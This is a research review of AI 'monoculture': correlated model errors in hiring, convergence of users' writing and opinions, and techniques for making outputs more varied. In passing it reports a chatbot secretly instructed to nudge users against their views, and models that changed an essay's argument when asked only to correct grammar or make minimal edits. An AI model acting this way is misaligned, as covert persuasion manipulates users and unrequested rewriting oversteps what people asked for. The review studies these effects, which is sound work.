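Models can agree more often than expected by chance without influencing one another or sharing a defect. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, both will be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so they will match in correctness on 58%. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45% of the time. Each model's overall accuracy is still 70%, but their results will match 70.5% of the time, even though one model's result on any given question doesn't affect the other's.

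Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two sets of answers that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

However, the adjustment can hide real monoculture. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished. It returned as they added models from other companies, because some of the questions were not hard for those models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

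Jo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a baseline that reflects what the researcher considers ordinary agreement, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. The choice matters less to a person harmed by the decisions. An applicant whom every model misjudges is equally badly off whether the models share a training set or the résumé is hard to assess. But the cause affects the remedy, since switching models won't help if the résumé is the problem.

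### Evidence from hiring

Kim and colleagues tested both the exclusion argument and the reply to it in simulated job markets. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, up to 20 firms offered the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, that share fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% expected if the firms had decided independently.

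Another simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so half the applicants always ended up without a job. As Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

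Employers did best with the latest models from different companies. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Post-training, the stage that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant, may increase agreement between models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared how ten open models chose between two candidates for each job before and after post-training. The share of candidates excluded by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase seems to reflect better judgment of qualifications, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and relevant degrees. But they were also 3.6% less likely than the basic versions to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten models shifting in this direction. After post-training, the share of candidates excluded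 by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on race, sex and age.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. With an average rejection rate of 41.8%, that share would be only about 0.02% if the decisions were independent, though this comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. The paper's own analysis also found that applicants were rejected for every position they applied to more often than chance predicts.

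The rejections partly reflected where people applied. When the researchers ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each person received at least one recommendation. But with a realistic number of applications, some people were still rejected everywhere they applied. To bring the share of such people below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

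Pooling the applications also hid differences between groups. Across all applications, Black applicants were recommended at 90% of the rate of White applicants, and only a rate below 80% counts as adverse impact. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

### From a shared model to a shared rubric or format

No published study appears to have isolated how a shared format or rubric affects who gets rejected everywhere. The pymetrics data are the closest evidence on a shared assessment method. All positions used the same 12 games, but employers generally had different scoring models, each trained on results from the employer's own staff. The excess rejections could come from the games, from the vendor's way of building models, or from real differences in ability that mattered to many employers.

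Bone and colleagues enforced the same JSON schema for every model, before and after post-training. The schema therefore can't explain why exclusion rose, but the experiment also can't show how much exclusion would have occurred without it. The models had to choose one of two candidates, and forced choices can turn weak preferences into large gaps. Bone and colleagues also had models rate one applicant at a time, but that changes the task as well as the format.

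Still, the theory gives some idea of what to expect. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that their concern extends to any evaluation that decision-makers share, and they name standardized tests as one possible source of correlation. A shared rubric could be another. Suppose each of five firms scores an applicant by adding two parts, one from the shared rubric and one from the firm's own model. Both parts follow the same normal distribution centered on zero, and a firm rejects anyone whose total is below zero.

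All five firms reject an applicant when the rubric's penalty is larger than each firm's own part of the score. The penalty and the five firms' parts are six independent numbers from the same distribution, so the chance that the penalty is the largest is one in six. Each firm still rejects half of its applicants, but about 17% of applicants are rejected by all five, compared with 3% if the firms were fully independent and 50% if their scores were identical. Using different models would prevent much of the exclusion but not the exclusion caused by the rubric.

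If the rubric's part of the score measures real ability, the extra agreement in this calculation is useful. The danger is a mistaken criterion that many institutions use, such as one that penalizes any gap in employment. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) that a single method of assessment magnifies its own flaws, and that people need several ways to demonstrate their abilities as well as several opportunities. This danger is plausible because, as noted earlier, different models repeated one another's errors when they judged by the same rubric, although they might have shared those errors without it.

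A data format such as JSON should have a weaker effect, because it doesn't specify grounds for rejecting anyone. Two lenders can use the same "decision" field but apply different standards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a study of code from data-science competitions. Programmers who use AI may adopt the same arbitrary defaults without solving problems in the same way.

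But format can also affect content. Asking for JSON made models' one-word answers more alike, though nobody has tested whether it does the same to decisions about people. The order of the answer options can also create shared errors. If several models tend to pick the first option and every institution lists "deny" first, the institutions may all deny the same borderline applicants. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* accounted for such tendencies when measuring agreement, because models don't choose evenly among the wrong options.

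An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same applications to several models under four conditions, with the rubric and the output format each either shared or different across models. Researchers would need to compare the share of applicants rejected by every model with the share expected if the decisions were independent, as Bommasani and colleagues' measure does. If a format raised each of five firms' rejection rates from 50% to 60%, the share of applicants rejected by all five would rise from 3% to 8% even if the decisions remained independent. The applications would also need known outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, so that researchers could distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct decisions.

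## Whether users of the same assistants receive and adopt the same framing

People also consult the same few assistants when they draft an essay, look for ideas or read up on a dispute. They may receive similar answers, and separately, their own writing or opinions may become more alike.

### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such questions from real conversations with GPT-4, including requests for stories, slogans and business ideas. They tested 100 of the questions on more than 70 models, and their main results cover 25 of those models. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

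The researchers compared answers by converting each one to an embedding, as Yun and colleagues did in their template experiments, and calculating the cosine similarity between pairs. In 79% of model-question combinations, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

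The similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for random pairs of answers is a low baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because most of those pairs answered different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, set a more demanding baseline by comparing answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted answers into ideas.

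Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for all pairs of answers to the same question, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than sharing a question would explain, but by a factor of two or three, which is much less than random pairs suggest. Jiang and colleagues now state in their paper that random pairs are not a matched baseline. This correction could be too large, because if models share a writing style, their different ideas will look more alike than different ideas from people would.

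When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In the original data, the share was 90.2%. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. One dominant answer is worse than two for someone who wants a fresh metaphor. However, most of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried produced more varied metaphors than time did.

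Neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares people's ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were more alike in all five, but the difference ranged widely, from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. In the one-word census, models also agreed on a favorite example more often than students did.

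In these tests, every model received the same question in the same words. Real users add details about themselves and their tasks, which should make the answers more varied. The questions also did not require a format, so the similarity comes from the models and the questions, not from a template.

### How the fields of a summary frame a dispute

A template can give many users the same framing even when the wording of the answers differs. Suppose a city asks residents whether to ban cars from its main street, and an assistant summarizes 100 comments. Its template requires the fields "for", "against" and "verdict", and the verdict must be either "for" or "against".

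| Position | Comments | Where the assistant can put it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 30 | "for" |
| Keep the street open to cars | 25 | "against" |
| Ban cars only on weekends | 35 | "for" or "against" |
| The real danger is a junction elsewhere, so this is the wrong question | 10 | "against", if anywhere |

The weekend ban has the most support but no field of its own, so the result depends on where the assistant files it, a choice the reader can't see. The ban wins 65 to 35 if the assistant counts the weekend ban's supporters as "for", and loses 70 to 30 if it counts them as "against". The ten residents who rejected the question now appear to defend traffic on the main street, though some of them may dislike that traffic.

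Different models could word these summaries differently and reach opposite verdicts, but every reader would see a dispute with two sides. Measures of similar wording would largely fail to detect this shared framing. A model writing in prose might also reduce the dispute to two sides, but it could mention the weekend ban as a separate option. With an enforced schema, it could mention the ban only in a field that labels it as something else.

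Nobody appears to have tested whether people who read such summaries come to see fewer options. Researchers could give one group the three fields and another group a prose summary of the same comments, then ask both groups to list the choices open to the city.

### Writing and ideas

The evidence that people's own work converges comes mainly from experiments that give some participants access to AI. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of such experiments in *Generative AI and Creativity* and found that people with AI help produced somewhat more creative work than people without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were less varied as a group (by 0.86 standard deviations).

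The estimate for variety comes from only six experiments in four studies, with 1,017 participants, and the results differed widely. Still, the estimated reduction was at least 0.65 whichever experiment was left out. The gain in creativity is less certain. It narrowly loses statistical significance when some experiments are left out, and *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that seeing AI ideas did not affect the creativity of people's own ideas.

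One of the four studies, by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, prompted much of the later work. Participants wrote short stories, some after seeing plot ideas from GPT-4. Stories by writers who could see one plot idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by writers who worked alone. For writers who could see five ideas, the increase was 8.9%.

Those writers received finished ideas and could not discuss them with the model. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use an assistant more as they normally would. In two preregistered experiments, 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use GPT-5-mini at least once but could otherwise use it as they liked. The researchers also promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for quality.

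They compared texts written with and without AI using seven embedding models, for both tasks and both bonuses, which makes 28 tests. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of them. These results are not independent, because the seven measures overlap, but chance alone would produce only one or two significant results on average.

Editing removed much of the similarity. Most participants asked the assistant for a complete draft, and the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted. The final AI-assisted stories were about as varied in wording as the unaided ones, but their embeddings were still closer together, which suggests that people changed the phrasing more than the narrative or style. Participants who kept little of the AI's text generally wrote stories as varied as those of people working alone. However, they chose how much to keep,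 so they may have been more independent writers to begin with.

The two bonuses also offer a hint that rubrics may make texts more alike. To earn the quality bonus, participants had to score well on a rubric, which for the pitches covered information and communication. On six of the seven measures, pitches written with AI were more varied when participants were paid for originality than when they were graded by the rubric. The difference for stories was not significant. The experiment can't show that the rubric itself made the pitches alike, because the originality bonus may have made the other group's pitches more varied.

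AI help can also change the position an essay takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who relied on it heavily. But only 27 of the 55 chose to rely on it heavily, and people without a firm view may have been more willing to let a model write for them.

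Their second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 students' essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments, and the researchers had three models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that took the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved them in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

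An assistant can introduce a shared framing while handling an ordinary request for help, even when no template requires it. In one case, Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar of an essay that concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. It gave the essay an optimistic ending, in which America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

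### Access to AI or the form of its help

Comparing people with and without AI measures the combined effect of the model, its suggestions and the way people use them, so it can't show whether a template contributed. A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of format by giving every group AI help, or AI-generated material, and varying its form between groups.

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three instructions. The first was only to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and improve the links between paragraphs. The third was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. GPT-5 then rated six features of each essay's structure.

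The essays became much more alike in cohesion, or how well their parts fit together. The variance fell by 70% to 78%, so the standard deviation roughly halved. This may partly reflect improvement in badly connected essays, which would bring them closer to the rest. But the essays varied more in how many perspectives they considered. The detailed instructions also made them vary more in depth of argument, whereas less specific instructions had made them more alike in depth.

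A more prescriptive request therefore doesn't always produce more uniform texts. But the students took no part in the revisions, so the experiment shows how a model changes essays, not what people learn to write. A model also did all the rating.

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment to test why the stories had converged. They suspected the cause was the prompt, because the original experiment had used the same prompt for every plot idea. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. When they had a model write plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes, the similarity between plots from different characters was 83.

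Writers with access to these more varied plots produced stories that were no more alike than stories written without AI. The plots also came from a newer model than Doshi and Hauser's, which might explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that a writing tool with one hidden prompt for all its users could make their writing more alike when the same model otherwise would not. The plots in both experiments were three sentences long, so format can't explain the result.

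People may also keep a way of thinking after they stop using an assistant. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a language model gave some participants strategies for coming up with ideas. When they later worked without the model, their ideas were still more alike. A strategy is somewhat like a template, because it organizes a person's thinking without supplying the answer. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports that people's ideas remained more alike 30 days after they lost access to ChatGPT, although their gain in creativity had disappeared.

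Both experiments used early models, and two results are weak evidence for claims about lasting change. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review a much larger literature in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* and argue that language models are narrowing how people write, see issues and reason. Yet much of the evidence they cite concerns text that models wrote or polished. For example, polishing makes it harder to guess an author's politics or personality from the text, but this doesn't show that the author has changed. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that no longitudinal studies have examined how people's reasoning changes with continued use.

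The table shows what each experiment varied. None of them compared a fixed output format with free text.

| Study | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
| Experiments on variety combined by Holzner and colleagues | Access to AI or its ideas |
| Jo and Raghavan | Access to AI, and the reward for the writer |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, new essays | Access to AI |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, revised essays | Whether a student or a model revised, and the instruction to the model |
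| Inoshita and colleagues | The instruction to the model |
| Wan and Kalman | Access to AI plots, which came from varied prompts |
| *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* | The kind of help, such as ideas or strategies |
| *When ChatGPT is gone* | Earlier access to AI |

### How far repeated framing changes opinions

Reading an answer can influence what people think even if they write nothing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed issues, some with an AI summary and some without. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its position. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Placement had no such effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

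That experiment measured opinions after a single exposure to a page the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a slant over a longer period of more ordinary use. First, 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited this to passing remarks when a conversation offered a natural opening.

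Eight weeks of using a chatbot with a hidden slant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 percentage point for the hidden slant and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true effect could be zero.

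One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never encountered its arguments, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give it chances to make them. If the slant affected only the other 60%, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations on average. That is only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so the lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. The arguments people did encounter were brief and infrequent.

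A required summary format could reach people more reliably, because it would shape every answer on a subject. An earlier test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media either favorably or in a balanced way. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is several times the effect of the hidden slant on basic income, but less than half that of the open conversation.

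A chatbot that pushed everyone in the same direction could shift average opinion without making people's views more alike. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot instead argued against whatever each person already believed, so persuading them would have brought supporters and opponents closer together.

These results are evidence against the fear that a subtle slant in everyday answers will quickly change what most users believe. They are less informative about the "for", "against" and "verdict" summary, because the researchers measured how much people supported a policy. A reader could keep the same opinion of the car ban and still forget that a weekend ban was possible.

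### Different answers as unequal treatment

Differences between the answers users receive can also be unfair. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) gives the example of two people preparing for the same job interview. One asks which data structures to review, and the other asks the same thing in slightly different words. If the assistant gives them different lists, one may be less prepared for the interview for no good reason. The same applies to questions about product warranties, company policies or financial disclosures, where customers are entitled to the same information however they ask. Similarly, changing only the style of Priest's complaints could change the remedy.

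Prabhune and colleagues treat such differences as a flaw that training should remove. They used pairs of questions that differed only in the user's gender, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl" at the end of a question about colleges. For each pair, a small Llama model with one billion parameters wrote several answers and received a reward with two parts:

reward = α × informativeness + β × consistency, where α + β = 1

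Informativeness is the entropy of the answer's text, which is higher when the text uses a wider and more even mix of symbols. Consistency is higher when the answers to the two versions have similar entropy.

Before training, the average entropy of job advice was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. Afterwards, it was 4.56 for both. The gap for investment advice shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so there was little proven inequality for the training to remove.

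Entropy is also a poor measure of equal treatment because it doesn't measure the content of the advice. Suppose the model tells a woman to consider "nursing, teaching" and a man to consider "engineering, finance". Each answer has a word-level entropy of 1 bit, so the consistency score would be perfect. To find out whether men and women receive the same information, researchers would need to compare the jobs, salaries and warnings in the answers.

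The argument for consistency is stronger than this experiment suggests. Sourati and colleagues worry about homogenization but accept that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects. Prabhune and colleagues accept that answers should vary when users' circumstances differ, as in tutoring or medical advice.

Much of the remaining conflict depends on whether a question has several good answers. An assistant could suggest different careers to different people and still treat men and women equally, as long as a user's gender didn't change the chance of each suggestion. Equal chances would not be enough for the two interview candidates, because both need to know what the interview will cover, and an equal chance of a complete list would not help the one who got an incomplete list.

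## Formats designed to keep answers varied

A format can also make a model's answers more varied if it has room for several answers and includes an instruction to make them differ. But variety helps only on some tasks, so an organization first has to decide which parts of an answer should vary and which should stay the same.

### When answers should differ

Jain and colleagues, who made this distinction between mathematics problems and stories, sort tasks into eight categories by what a user would consider a meaningful difference between two answers. Three of the categories show the range:

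| Task | Example | What should stay the same | What should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | The answer | Nothing |
| One solution, several methods | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | The solution | The method |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | Nothing in particular | The suggestions or views |

One way to answer the second question is to list the divisors of 196 and count them, which gives nine. Another is to factor 196 as 2² × 7² and calculate (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9. The first question is more ambiguous than it looks, because Mexico has the most people and Argentina has the most land.

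People seem to share most of these intuitions. In a small study, 22 people judged whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed meaningfully. Half saw the definition for the task's category and half relied on their own judgment, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Verdicts from language-model judges that used the categories correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance. The study left out mathematics problems because the participants lacked the background to judge them.

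The answer to a single question may also need both consistency and variety. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that answers should be consistent for factual accuracy and safety, but varied for creative or exploratory use and for fair representation of different groups. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should always get the same facts about drug interactions and the same protection from dangerous doses, but also a range of possible treatments. A template could have fixed fields for the warnings and a list for the treatments.

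Dhingra also distinguishes variety within one answer from variety between answers. If every patient receives the same list of six treatments, each patient has a choice, but none of them hears about treatments that aren't on the list.

### Five requests or one list of five

In verbalized sampling, a model gives several answers at once, each with a probability. The prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tells the model to write five responses, each in its own pair of tags containing the text and a numeric probability. One version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, to get less common ones.

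Zhang and colleagues trace the sameness of ordinary answers partly to the people who rate answers for training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Here "typical" means more probable according to a base model, one that has not yet had assistant training. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes the base model's probability P for each answer as follows:

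new probability ∝ P^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here, α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the most common answer.

Suppose an app asks a model to name the heroine of a story, and the base model chooses Elara 40% of the time, Maya and Nora 20% each, and Ines and Tova 10% each. If γ is 4, Elara's share after training is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 2 × 0.2⁴ + 2 × 0.1⁴), or 88%.

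Five separate requests for one name might then return Elara, Elara, Elara, Maya, Elara. Slightly more than half the time, all five would be Elara, because each request has no record of the names already used. Zhang and colleagues give a real case in which five separate requests for a joke about cars returned the same joke about a flat tire.

One request for five names with probabilities might instead return Elara (0.40), Maya (0.20), Nora (0.20), Ines (0.10) and Tova (0.10). The names differ because the model is told to give five and writes each one in the same text as the names before it. In this example, the stated probabilities happen to match the base model's.

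If the app needs only one name, its software still has to choose, and the result depends on how it does so:

| How the app gets one name | Chance of Elara | Chance that two users get the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a single name | 88% | 79% |
| Takes the most probable name from the list | 100% | 100% |
| Draws from the list by stated probability | 40% | 26% |
| Draws from the list with equal chances | 20% | 20% |

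An app that always takes the top name gives its users less variety than one that never asks for a list. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument for their method also depends on a random draw. They assume that a model returns the same list every time, and show that drawing from it by the stated probabilities can still reproduce the base model's variety if the probabilities are accurate and the list is long enough. Length matters because a fixed list of five would limit all users to the same five names.

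### What the probabilities add

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as separate requests on a measure of variety based on embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
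| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of the improvement came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

The embedding scores pool 30 answers to each prompt, taken from six lists of five, so they measure variety across whole lists, not how much would remain if software picked one answer for each user. In another experiment, models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to charity, and software picked one of several candidate replies at each turn. The resulting donations were closer to those of real participants than donations from ordinary prompting were.

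Zhang and colleagues report that writing quality, as rated by a model judge, stayed comparable overall, though both kinds of list lowered it somewhat, especially with smaller models. Asking for reasoning before the list avoided this loss in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. However, an app that uses only one of five answers still pays for all five.

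Later tests suggest that the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model gave when it could list up to 100. GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain request for all the answers and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. GPT-4o covered only 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 76.3% with a similar prompt that didn't ask for probabilities. The rest of the prompt therefore mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

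Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, compared the methods on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Plain lists often produced more variety than verbalized sampling and every other earlier method they tried. The researchers suggest this may be because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, many more than earlier studies did.

Longer lists are not always better. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tested whether models could produce values that followed a given distribution. Models generally matched the distribution better with lists of ten than with single values, but the improvement was smaller with lists of 35. A Llama model with one billion parameters did worse with lists of either length than with single values.

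### Letting software make the choices

Geng and colleagues' own method has the model list new options for each answer instead of relying on one fixed list. The model first names the decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model repeats this step for each remaining decision, listing options that take the earlier choices into account, and then writes the answer. Five decisions with six options each would allow 6⁵ = 7,776 different plans.

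When Claude Opus 4.8 answered open-ended chat questions 256 times each, this method produced 7.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests. About 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. The comparison excluded answers below 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers to the same question, so poor answers could not inflate the score. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and the method needs several steps for every answer.

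Software can also choose among answers by tracking what it has already used. *Lost in the Request* (2026) used this method to get varied rewrites of requests to email assistants. When asked for one rewrite at a time, the model kept using the same stock opening, so the prompt was changed to request six candidates in a JSON array, each with a different framing. A program discarded candidates that failed automatic checks and kept the one whose opening words it had used least. JSON was compatible with variety here because the format had room for six answers and the prompt specified how they should differ.

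A record like this prevents repetition within one organization, but two organizations starting from the same list may still make the same choices. Consulting several models may not solve the problem either. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026), which compares ranked lists from many models, warns that users may mistake agreement among systems for several independent possibilities.

Random choice is better suited to naming a character than to deciding on a loan. When the answer determines what happens to a person, software should choose randomly only among options that the evidence supports equally, such as tied candidates.

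### Are the stated probabilities accurate?

A stated probability can match how often people write something without matching how often it is true or how many people believe it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability, the probabilities, averaged over ten runs, were close to how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text. Such probabilities are useful for imitating ordinary writing but would be a poor basis for choosing a state for a new office.

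For opinions, the probabilities can also match one population more closely than others. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared six models' stated distributions of opinion with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. All six matched the United States best, though sometimes by a small margin. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.917 for the United States and 0.908 for Chile. An assistant that drew its answers from these distributions would give varied opinions, but in proportions closest to American ones.

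Models also tend to overstate their confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes research showing that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Newer models may state their confidence more reliably. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were less reliable than frequencies from repeated answers, but that the two were about equally useful for GPT-5.4-nano.

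A model's stated probabilities can even be more accurate than a distribution built up from many simulated individuals. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models predicted how people behave in nine tasks, and they tended to be more accurate when they described the whole distribution at once. Accuracy on one set of questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, so an organization that relies on the probabilities should check them against real data. Without such data, it can draw from the list with equal chances, as long as every option is acceptable.

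### Telling the model which difference counts

Instructing a model to give "different" answers can produce the wrong kind of variety, such as several answers to a question that has only one. Jain and colleagues' task-dependent sampling is designed to prevent this. The model first assigns the request to one of the eight categories, and a second prompt then specifies what should differ. For a mathematics problem, this is the strategy, and the prompt includes a statement that there is one correct answer. For a story, it is elements such as tone, genre and point of view.

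One study tested five models on 344 prompts, with five answers to each. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was usually wrong. With a task-dependent prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer. On mathematics problems, task-dependent prompts produced two or three different methods, while the general requests did not produce different methods.

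The additional instruction made no significant difference on questions with many correct answers, such as naming one Spanish-speaking country, where it's already obvious what a different answer would be. On open-ended tasks, including creative writing and advice, the instruction increased meaningful variety in all five models.

The effect on quality depends on how the researchers measured it. Scores from a general model showed a clear trade-off between quality and variety in vocabulary. But language-model judges using a checklist for each prompt and a five-point scale found almost no loss of quality as GPT-4o's answers became more varied. Jain and colleagues conclude that the usual trade-off may come from measuring quality and variety badly. This is plausible because a general scoring model may penalize a story for being unusual, but a five-point scale could also miss small losses.

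The first step can also fail, since the commercial models chose the right category about 85% of the time and the open models only about 50%. If a model treats a historical question as creative writing, the instruction to vary the answer could lead it to invent facts. An organization with a fixed template can avoid this risk by writing the instruction for each field by hand, because it already knows what each field is for.

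### Steering toward unused parts of a grammar

The methods above work through prompts, but software can also encourage variety while enforcing a format. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) modifies constrained decoding so that it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid tokens.

Their software represents the grammar as an automaton, a map of states with permitted moves between them. In an email address, for example, typing "@" moves the automaton from the user's name to the domain. The software counts how often earlier outputs made each move, then raises the scores of tokens that lead along rarely used paths:

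new score = model's score + strength × range × (reward / penalty)

The reward is larger for less-used paths. The penalty grows when the current output keeps returning to the same state, which prevents endless loops. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the permitted tokens, so the adjustment is large enough to matter but stays in proportion to those scores.

Luan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to generate 1,000 outputs for each of four grammars. The table shows how much of each automaton the outputs reached and a variety score that estimates how many effectively different strings they contained.

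| Grammar | States reached, ordinary | States reached, steered | Variety score, ordinary | Variety score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 18.6% | 95.4% | 702 | 708 |
| Web color code | 17.0% | 62.5% | 98 | 170 |
| JSON record with name, gender and age | 31.9% | 56.5% | 15 | 56 |
| Any text without the word "bomb" | 50.0% | 83.3% | 477 | 492 |

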